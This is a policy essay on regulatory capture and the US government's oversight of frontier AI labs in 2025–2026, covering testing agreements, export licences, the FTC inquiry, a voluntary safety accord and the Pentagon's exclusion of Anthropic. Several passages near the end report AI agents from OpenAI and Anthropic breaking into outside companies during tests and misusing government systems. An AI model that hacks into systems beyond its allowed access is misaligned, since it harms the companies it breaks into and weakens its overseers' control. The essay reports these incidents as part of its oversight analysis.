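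Stigler's kind of capture produces more regulation. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) describe a second kind, "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. They think most of the capture that has worried people in recent decades is corrosive. In one of their examples, two federal banking agencies ruled in the years before the 2008 financial crisis that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. The federal campaign against state AI laws is more like this than like the truck limits, though that alone doesn't make it capture.

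Carpenter and Moss also think people diagnose capture far too easily. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the new federal railway commission. He expected the commission to come to take "the business and railroad view of things" and to shield the companies from harsher laws. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured their regulator, but it only records a prediction by one lawyer with a stake in the outcome.

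To meet the standard that Carpenter and Moss propose, someone who alleges capture should show:

- what the public interest is, stated specifically enough that others could prove the claim wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

On this view, showing that a firm gained from a decision or had a motive to seek it does not prove capture. The same standard applies to "cultural capture", in which officials come to share an industry's assumptions and vocabulary. A change in the intellectual climate counts as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately worked to produce it for their own benefit.

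The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss concede in a footnote that even their best candidate, the Civil Aeronautics Board, does not clearly meet it, because the proof of industry intent is weak. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases. That trade-off seems right for a scholar who wants to accuse an agency of capture, but a legislator deciding whether to add an audit requirement can reasonably act on weaker evidence, because an audit is a precaution.

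They also separate weak capture, in which regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. They suspect that most capture is weak, and so a reason to repair the regulator rather than abolish it.

Their definition has a larger limitation when the government is itself a patron, because it requires the industry to have acted. A government might spare a lab without being lobbied, because its own analysts rely on the lab's model. This would not count as capture under the definition, but the regulator would still have lost some of its independence. A finding that the labs have not captured any regulator would therefore leave open whether patronage does harm.

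### Four ways patronage can weaken a regulator

When the government relies on a product, a penalty that takes it off the market also disrupts the offices that use it. If this affects a regulator's decisions, the regulator will treat similar faults differently depending on whether the government uses the product, or grant exemptions that keep the government supplied. This change in the regulator's behavior should appear at about the time the government began relying on the product.

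A regulator and a firm may share a goal, such as cheaper electricity, better access to health care or a lead over China. The firm's violations can then seem acceptable for the sake of progress. The sign of this is that the regulator punishes a violation committed for profit but overlooks the same violation when it serves the shared goal.

*Reliance on the firm's information.* Regulators of complicated products often need the maker's data and engineers to judge whether the product is safe. The firm can leave things out, and it may be slow to answer the next request from an official who seems too suspicious. Such a regulator would probably rarely contradict the firm's own tests, and would probably learn of serious faults late, from accidents, journalists or foreign regulators.

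Officials sometimes worry about the effects of punishing a national champion, a firm that employs so many people or matters so much to a country's standing that harming it seems risky. The sign of this is that enforcement against similarly serious violations weakens as a firm's importance grows, especially when politicians are most exposed, such as before an election. A home regulator may also act more slowly than foreign regulators with no stake in the firm.

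All these signs have innocent explanations. A foreign regulator that acted sooner may have been hasty, and a regulator that agrees with a firm's tests may have found them to be good.

### Regulators that also promoted their industry

The Atomic Energy Commission is the classic American example of a dual mandate, a legal duty to both promote and regulate an industry. Under a 1954 law, it encouraged private companies to build nuclear power stations, licensed them and oversaw their safety. At public hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the commission's own research programme voiced doubts about reactors' emergency cooling systems, and critics accused the commission of downplaying such doubts. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

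This looks like the effect of shared goals. It was not obviously capture, because Congress rather than the industry gave the commission both jobs. Staff habits take much longer to change than an agency's legal duties, and splitting the commission helped less than its critics had hoped. The new regulator inherited the old commission's regulatory staff. Four years after the agency opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the presidential commission that investigated found that some of the old promotional outlook had survived.

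The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected the royalties and regulated drilling safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and starting a vast oil spill. Commentators quickly blamed capture. A columnist quoted by Carpenter and Moss called the agency a "rubber stamp for BP", the company drilling the well. Investigators had found agency staff accepting gifts from oil companies. The government soon split the agency into separate offices for leasing, revenue and safety.

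Christopher Carrigan, a scholar of regulation, argues that the agency's dual mandate did not cause its failure, contrary to the usual diagnosis. His chapter is one of several in Carpenter and Moss's book that conclude that capture is diagnosed too often. The politics of the time support his argument. Presidents of both parties wanted more offshore drilling, and Barack Obama had announced plans to open new areas three weeks before the explosion. An agency responsible only for safety would have worked for the same president and asked the same Congress for money. If political priorities were the cause, the reorganisation addressed the wrong problem, although keeping the people who collect oil revenue away from safety decisions still seems sensible.

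The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a useful case because it lost its dual mandate to promote and regulate aviation long before its worst recent failure. Congress removed promotion from its duties in 1996. In 2018 and 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software relying on a single faulty sensor pushed their noses down.

Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the FAA, under a system of delegation that Congress had encouraged. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the plane's flight-control software. The FAA had relied on Boeing for information that turned out to be wrong. It needed enough engineers of its own to notice what Boeing had left out, and changing its formal duties would not have solved the problem.

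Boeing is also about as clear a national champion as the United States has. After the second crash, China grounded the 737 MAX first, the European Union followed the next day, and the FAA did so a day later. The delay is consistent with a fear of harming a national champion, but the FAA said it had been waiting for evidence linking the two crashes, and flight data that appeared to link them arrived the day it grounded the aircraft. It then kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months. In 2024, after a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight, the FAA capped Boeing's production. Disaster can evidently make a regulator tough on a national champion. Regulators of frontier AI may not get such clear warnings, since a leaked capability or slowly spreading misuse doesn't leave wreckage to examine.

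### Do governments punish the firms they need less?

Large employers are one kind of firm that governments need, because voters who lose their jobs blame politicians. Heese examined whether the SEC goes easier on them. He searched 93,207 firm-years (one company in one year) between 1982 and 2012 for misstated accounts that the SEC later acted on. He then paired companies in the top quarter by number of employees with smaller employers that had similar assets, accounting quality, political donations and distance from an SEC office.

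The SEC took enforcement action in 0.5% of firm-years at the large employers, compared with 1.3% at the matched companies. On most of Heese's measures, the large employers' accounting was if anything worse, so the gap doesn't seem to be because they cheated less. The gap also remained among companies that shareholders had sued. Those lawsuits are useful evidence because shareholders' lawyers have no reason to protect jobs.

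The evidence that politics caused the gap is less secure. Heese found no general tendency for the SEC to spare large employers in presidential election years, only a tendency to spare those based in closely contested states with many electoral votes. The published version, *The Political Influence of Voters’ Interests on SEC Enforcement* (Heese 2019), reports similar patterns where unemployment was high and a local member of Congress sat on a committee that oversaw the SEC. Varma, in *The politics of SEC enforcement or is it data mining?*, asked whether such results come from searching the data until a pattern appears. The lack of an election-year effect for large employers in general gives that worry some weight, though the gap between large and small employers does not depend on such an effect.

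The leniency may also have been deliberate. Mary Jo White, while she chaired the SEC, said prosecutors should consider the collateral consequences of charging a company. That position is defensible, since employees who did nothing wrong can lose their jobs if the company collapses. But frontier labs employ few people relative to their value, so concern about jobs would protect them less than it protects a carmaker. To spare a lab for similar reasons, officials would have to fear losing something other than jobs, such as a technological lead.

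Californian hospitals offer a closer example of a regulator sharing goals with the organisations it regulates. Heese, Krishnan and Moers (2015), in *Regulator Leniency and Mispricing in Beneficent Nonprofits*, studied "upcoding", in which a hospital records a patient's illness as more serious than it is so that the insurer pays more. Federal health officials want to stop this, but they also want hospitals to treat uninsured patients and train doctors, both of which lose money.

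The study covered 557 hospital-years at nonprofit hospitals from 1996 to 1998. Hospitals that provided more charity care and training upcoded no less than the others, but fewer of them were convicted under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. Enforcement was stricter towards upcoding hospitals that seemed to be chasing a financial target. This is almost exactly the pattern we would expect if enforcers were more lenient towards hospitals that shared their goals.

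From 1999 to 2007, once hospitals could see who got punished, the charitable ones upcoded more than the rest. In earlier years, the link between charity and upcoding was weak or absent. Heese and colleagues conclude that the charitable hospitals had learned they could get away with it. That is plausible, but a 1997 law had also limited federal money for training doctors, so teaching hospitals had a new need for income at about the same time.

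Heese and colleagues distinguish this leniency from capture, because some of the extra money probably paid for the care of poor patients. Leniency towards an AI lab might serve a public purpose, as leniency towards a charity hospital may have done, but it might also teach the lab that it can ignore a rule as long as it remains useful.

Ownership ties a government to an organisation more closely than patronage does. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When governments regulate governments*, compared public and private facilities under American clean-air and drinking-water laws. The sample included more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities over 2001–2011, according to Government Executive (2015). Publicly owned facilities broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them when they did.

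Konisky and Teodoro argue that this is partly because punishing a fellow agency can hurt a regulator politically, since that agency can appeal to the same politicians. The finding is relevant mainly to the proposals for the government to take shares in OpenAI and its rivals, though holding a 5% stake in a company is very different from a city running its own waterworks.

Some evidence suggests, however, that winning government business brings a company additional scrutiny. Samuels (2018) describes the federal government's monitoring of its suppliers as far more detailed than an outside auditor's. *Targets of Convenience?*, by Gillette, Polk and Stinson, found that companies with the largest federal contracts, and those that relied most on such contracts, drew more attention from the tax authorities. Without direct records of audits, the paper inferred this attention from how much companies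 discussed the tax agency in their annual reports and how many disputed tax positions ended in a settlement.

Their explanation is that contractors are easy targets, because a company that depends on government money won't fight a tax inspector very hard. But when they ran similar tests for other regulators, they mostly found the opposite, so the tax agency may be an exception.

Neither reason for extra scrutiny applies well to the labs' defence work. The monitoring that Samuels describes comes from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, but the Pentagon wrote its 2025 prototype agreements outside that regulation. The labs are also not easy targets, because so little of their revenue comes from the Pentagon.

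### A checklist for AI

Applying these ideas to a new industry takes judgment. An essay in ProMarket notes that there are still no agreed measures of capture, and too few qualified people who could apply them without bias. The questions below will not produce a score. A bad answer to one of them proves little, but several bad answers about the same regulator would be stronger evidence of capture.

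1. Can the regulator order a lab to do something, and has it ever done so to a lab that the government relied on and favoured at the time?
2. After it acted against a lab, did anyone dismiss its leaders, cut its budget or overrule it?
3. Does it treat similar faults alike, whether or not the government uses the model?
4. Does it, or the official it reports to, also have the job of promoting the labs?
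5. Can it test a model without the developer's help, and how often do its findings contradict the developer's?
6. When outside researchers or foreign regulators find a serious fault in an American model, how long does it take to respond?
7. If it weakened a rule, had the labs asked for the change, and would officials probably have made it anyway?

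## What federal overseers did in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026 federal bodies dealt with the frontier labs mostly through agreements and promises that a lab could decline. Two of them also used compulsory powers. The Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to two of its models in June 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI that October. (The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic also had legal force, but the Pentagon was acting as a buyer.)

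| Date | Act | Whom it bound | What a company risked by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Commerce turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI | No company | Nothing |
| December 2025 | FTC cancelled its order against Rytr | No company; it freed one | Nothing |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 on testing before release | Federal agencies | No legal penalty |
| June 2026 | Commerce's letter to Anthropic | Anthropic | Penalties under export-control law |
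| September 2026 | White House accord | No company, legally | Bad publicity |
| October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force's mandate to report incidents | All AI companies, as announced | Unclear |
| October 2026 | FTC's demands for documents | Anthropic and OpenAI | A court order to comply |

### Testing by agreement

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI, he presented it as a break with the past. He complained of "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to the Department of Commerce.

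CAISI continued the old institute's testing. It kept the agreements the institute had signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, after renegotiating them to fit the new administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. In May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

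Developers frequently provide CAISI with versions of a model that have their safeguards weakened or removed, so testers can find out what the model could do for someone who had defeated its safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

Few outside researchers get access like this. But the labs grant it voluntarily, and when a test goes badly the agreements rely on "voluntary product improvements". The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the original agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The additions of May 2026 brought in more of those companies, although Meta was not among the ones NIST named. There is still little public transparency. The known published evaluations all cover Chinese models, so outsiders cannot tell how often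 CAISI has found a fault in an American model that its developer had missed.

### The testing order of June 2026

An earlier draft of Executive Order 14409 asked for access to advanced models 90 days before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, and from other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump signed the order on 2 June, with early access limited to 30 days.

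Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the full text. The process works like this:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
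3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

Every step after the first requires the developer's consent. Thirty days is a maximum, so a lab that allowed only two would still meet the terms. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models.

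The tests cover only hacking. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was poor at finding software flaws would not qualify, though CAISI could test it under its own agreements.

The order also gives the decision to an agency with a stake in it. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, the labs' largest federal customer, while NIST, where CAISI sits, has only a consulting role. In the same order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This is sensible, since a model that finds security holes can help a hospital close them, but it means the government is checking the most capable hacking models while also helping to distribute them.

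The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. On 4 August officials went through a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The White House did not plan to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Fortune (2026) reported that few companies outside the meeting knew the thresholds or who the trusted partners were.

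There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. But the White House could say how many models the government has reviewed, and which companies took part, without revealing the questions.

The labs have cooperated anyway. The government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, and Google said later that month that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) suggested that taking part might become an industry norm.

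### The letter that took two models off the market

The Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing. The requirement does not legally conflict with the order, because the order's restriction applies only to its own testing section and leaves each department's other powers intact.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence without making a general rule. According to Mayer Brown, the legal grounds were a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. But the letter covered every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown found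 no precedent for using these grounds so broadly, though it accepted that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern.

A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let Commerce control remote access to technology. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that legislators think Commerce currently lacks this power.

Whatever its legal merits, the letter was the only act in the table that forced a lab to fix a dangerous fault before it could go on selling a model. According to Forlini, the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security and then made them available again.

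Other developers learned little about how to avoid getting a similar letter. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish technical thresholds under an existing export-control category for new technologies. Published thresholds would give every lab the same warning and make it easier to see whether Commerce treated similar models alike.

### How the FTC cancelled an order and opened an inquiry

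The AI Action Plan asked the FTC to look for past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 the commission set aside its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant and is not a frontier lab. According to Inside Privacy, this was the commission's first action under the plan.

In 2024, under Biden, the FTC had accused Rytr of selling a tool that could write unlimited customer reviews from a few words of instruction, letting subscribers produce thousands of fake ones. The commission argued that offering the tool was itself an unfair practice, and that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive people.

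Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against the case at the time, before the Action Plan existed. He and another commissioner argued that the complaint alleged no actual injury to consumers and gave too little weight to the tool's honest uses. The commission repeated much of this reasoning when it cancelled the order, according to Reed Smith. Ferguson's view is reasonable, since almost any writing software can produce a fake review.

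The decision reaches beyond Rytr, because the FTC also narrowed the second theory. It listed three situations in which courts have held a company responsible for giving others the means to deceive:

- it supplied sellers with deceptive marketing material
- its product was inherently deceptive
- it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the product to break the law

A general-purpose chatbot does not fit easily into any of these. The FTC still acted against fake reviews, however, announcing warning letters to ten companies about half an hour after it announced the Rytr decision.

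By then the commission had only two of its five members, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, as Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) noted. Trump had dismissed the two Democrats in March 2025. Ferguson and Meador also cast the only votes on an unrelated inquiry into personalised pricing in October 2026, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026).

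The FTC's inquiry into the labs raises a different legal problem from the Rytr case, because much of it concerns what the companies' own systems did rather than what customers did with them. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that an official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September 2026, the day after the White House accord. The official described it as industry-wide. *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (Infobae, 2026) reports that it includes Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, an independent research group that both companies have used to analyse incidents involving their AI agents. Infobae cites Reuters as calling it the first official US enforcement action over AI agents that got out of control.

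On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the agency wanted records of security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The marketing materials could matter most, because a lab that advertised its systems as safe while it knew of serious failures may have deceived its customers, and the FTC has long experience with such cases.

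On 26 October the agency followed up by demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic, which was applying to sell shares to the public, warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. By 4 November the FTC had announced no legal action against Anthropic or OpenAI.

A court can order a company to comply with these demands, so the FTC should be able to get the information it wants. Its power to punish is weaker. In a first case of unfair or deceptive conduct, the agency usually obtains an order governing the company's future behaviour, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Cancelling an old order, as in Rytr's case, removes the risk of those fines.

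### What the September accord requires

The accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026 is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding". As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should stop models from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways.
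2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, but the law backs that procedure. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison, and a public body inspects the auditors. Under the accord, a lab hires its own auditor, whose reports go to a committee of the lab's board.

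The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* noted that the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what they agreed to. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the public should trust self-policing so much after the recent hacking incidents. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord "a start", according to Basu, while Sacks treated it as a success in itself.

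The companies say in the accord that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into "laws and regulations". The accord might already have some indirect legal effect. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception, as it has in many privacy cases, so a lab that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord would risk FTC action.

On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order imposes no safety duties, but agencies have taken it seriously. The FTC used "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in its October orders on personalised pricing.

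The accord acquired dates on 3 December 2026, when administration officials met the six signatories (SpaceX now represents xAI). CNA (2026) reported the White House's account of what the companies had agreed:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced how it will put internal controls in place |
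| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance |

The last of these is something the companies "will aim to" do. Still, the dates are useful because journalists and legislators can check on 1 January whether each company has an auditor, though they will find it much harder to judge whether the auditor is any good. CNA's report mentions no penalty for missing a deadline and doesn't say what the minimum standards require, so a company could meet every date and still have weak controls.

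### Does the Super Intelligence Force oversee or promote?

Trump said at the signing that he would name someone to oversee the accord, along with a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Within days he announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton. FTC Chairman Ferguson is a co-chair.

Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* described the group as seemingly aimed more at advancing American industry than at regulating it. Its public acts so far look more like oversight, though soft. In October, after Anthropic's models had used government systems in ways that Curi's report calls "fraudulent", the Force announced that all AI companies must immediately report and fix such incidents. The mandate was needed because Anthropic and OpenAI had been slow to report some of theirs, according to Infobae. But neither Infobae nor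 Curi names a law behind the mandate or a penalty for ignoring it.

The December meeting was also partly promotional. Besides setting deadlines, officials and the companies jointly repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may well be correct, but the public would have more reason to trust it if the overseers had announced it without the companies whose discoveries they were assessing.

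So the Force does some of both, and Ferguson's position in it is awkward. He chairs the FTC, which is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and co-chairs the Force, which works with them on a voluntary accord. This could strengthen the Force, since a lab that hides an incident from it also risks angering the chairman of the FTC. Or it could make the labs more guarded, if they suspect that what they report in October will be used as evidence in a case the following spring.

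It also brings the FTC closer to the White House. Congress designed the commission to make its own enforcement decisions, but its chairman now sits on a presidential task force, and the commission acted on a presidential plan in the Rytr case.

### Congress and the states

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027, and their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. Until then, most of them can do little more than write letters. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, have kept a record of what members say they will investigate. The entries from late November include:

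- a request by 37 House Democrats for an investigation of Google, over a plan to cut off its search engine for schools that disable AI for students
- questions from 27 House Democrats to 12 technology contractors about the Homeland Security Department's use of their products
- a promise by Jim Himes, a senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, to pursue how Nvidia's most advanced chips reached China

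Federal overseers' actions in 2025 and 2026 mostly concerned children, surveillance and chips, rather than whether frontier models are safe to release. Some Republicans are also worried about chips, and one sought answers about Nvidia's chief executive.

A subpoena can uncover test results and internal warnings that the executive branch has kept private, and hearings can embarrass a lab into changing its behaviour. But creating a duty to test models would require a law, which Trump could veto.

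The states have gone further. Pillsbury (2026) noted that California and New York have both passed laws on frontier models. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws mainly impose duties to disclose, like those in Biden's revoked order, but these duties are set by statute.

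State prosecutors can also use ordinary consumer law. On 14 October 2026, the day the FTC sent its demands, eight states sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about how safe ChatGPT is.

Meanwhile, the federal government has been trying to limit state regulation of AI. After Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. A bipartisan draft bill that appeared in early June 2026 would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. If the framework contained strict duties, the labs might face tighter rules than before, and would have one set to follow instead of several. If it relied on voluntary testing, the override would remove some of the few binding safety rules that now apply to them.

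### How federal bodies treated xAI and OpenAI

xAI and OpenAI both supplied the Pentagon while their systems were causing serious trouble elsewhere.

xAI won its Pentagon contract a week after its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler. The episode is a poor test of federal regulators, because no federal law forbids a chatbot from saying such things and free-speech law would make such a law hard to write. As a buyer, though, the government could have declined to award the contract.

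A more serious episode followed around the turn of 2026, when users of X, Musk's social network, got Grok to make sexualised images of real women and of children. California's attorney general opened an investigation in January. The Pentagon kept xAI as a supplier and in May 2026 included it in the classified-network agreements. CAISI announced its testing agreement with xAI the same month, but CAISI's tests are about national security and would not normally cover such images. The Justice Department sided with xAI in court over the Colorado law, which had nothing to do with the images.

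The FTC's record on xAI is less clear. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including xAI and OpenAI, to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. The orders were part of a compulsory study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. In its 2026 inquiry, the agency has said that people at AI companies other than Anthropic received demands for testimony, but it has not named the companies, so xAI could be one of them.

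OpenAI's case involved a clearer injury to someone else. In July 2026 its models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reached a new agreement with civilian agencies in September and made its pledge to the Genesis Mission in October. The FTC demanded documents that same month, about three months after the break-in.

The Commerce Department had acted much faster against Anthropic in June, over a way to bypass its models' safeguards. In that case, Commerce could at least argue that export controls applied, because foreign intelligence services might exploit the models. Those controls have no obvious bearing on a lab whose agents break into an American company during a test.

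In Executive Order 14409, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to get into a computer illegally. But the main federal hacking statute generally requires intent, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that OpenAI meant its agents to attack Hugging Face. Ferguson's comments to Reuters suggest how the FTC might get around this problem. He said that the logs showed the AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own, and that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots cause. Consumer law does not usually require intent, so the FTC could act against careless testing if it can show that consumers were likely to be harmed.

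Anthropic's models had also broken into outside companies, so its treatment can be compared more closely with OpenAI's. The FTC sent both companies similar demands on the same day, even though the Pentagon was buying from one and had excluded the other. The FTC may have treated them less evenly when it later demanded testimony. It confirmed that it wanted to question Anthropic's executives but would not say whether it had asked to question OpenAI's.

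## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the court cases

Until early 2026, the Pentagon depended more on Anthropic than on any other frontier lab. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon's security agency had cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) gives the fullest public account of how the relationship ended. Lin found no evidence in the record that anyone at the Pentagon had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk before the last week of February.

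### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic's rules for military customers were looser than its rules for the public. They allowed work such as offensive cyber operations and analyzing foreign intelligence, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without human involvement. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

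In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses", the standard that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later ordered for every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would protect people less than it seemed to. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could kill people.

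In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in a statement quoted by WFMD that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If both sides meant what they said, their dispute was more about who would decide on future uses of Claude than about any use already planned.

Amodei negotiated mainly with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Michael still owned his xAI shares when the two began exchanging emails in December, and he sold them in January. The emails were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it could not accept his terms.

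### Three days from ultimatum to ban

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic executives. According to the company's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called their concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats contradict each other, since together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to lose.

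Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and other agencies that already relied on it got six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, his post barred military suppliers from buying Claude subscriptions even for work unrelated to the military.

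Civilian agencies acted within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and officials at the State Department told staff to cancel everything with the company. Two agencies with some legal protection from the president also turned away from Claude. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it the next day, and the Securities and Exchange Commission removed it from its systems. The speed suggests that a president's public anger at a firm can strongly influence agencies that are meant to keep some distance from him, although choosing software is different from deciding whom to penalise.

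The formal designations came on 3 March, and Anthropic learned of them on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which dates from 2010, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives similar powers to the heads of federal agencies generally. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, described the 2018 law as rarely used.

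Both laws address the risk that someone will tamper with a product before or after the government buys it. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The 2018 law covers such acts by "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American company not suspected of working for a foreign power.

The two laws also lead to different courts. A supplier excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to seek review in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as explained by Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The challenge to the 2010 designation could begin in an ordinary district court. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in Washington and one in California. Together they have left the government's four measures in different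 positions:

| Measure | Whom it restricted | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | Every federal agency | Unlawful retaliation, according to the California court |
| Hegseth's ban on commerce with Anthropic | Every company that does business with the military | Unlawful; the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Suppliers of the Pentagon's national security systems | Struck down on 27 August |
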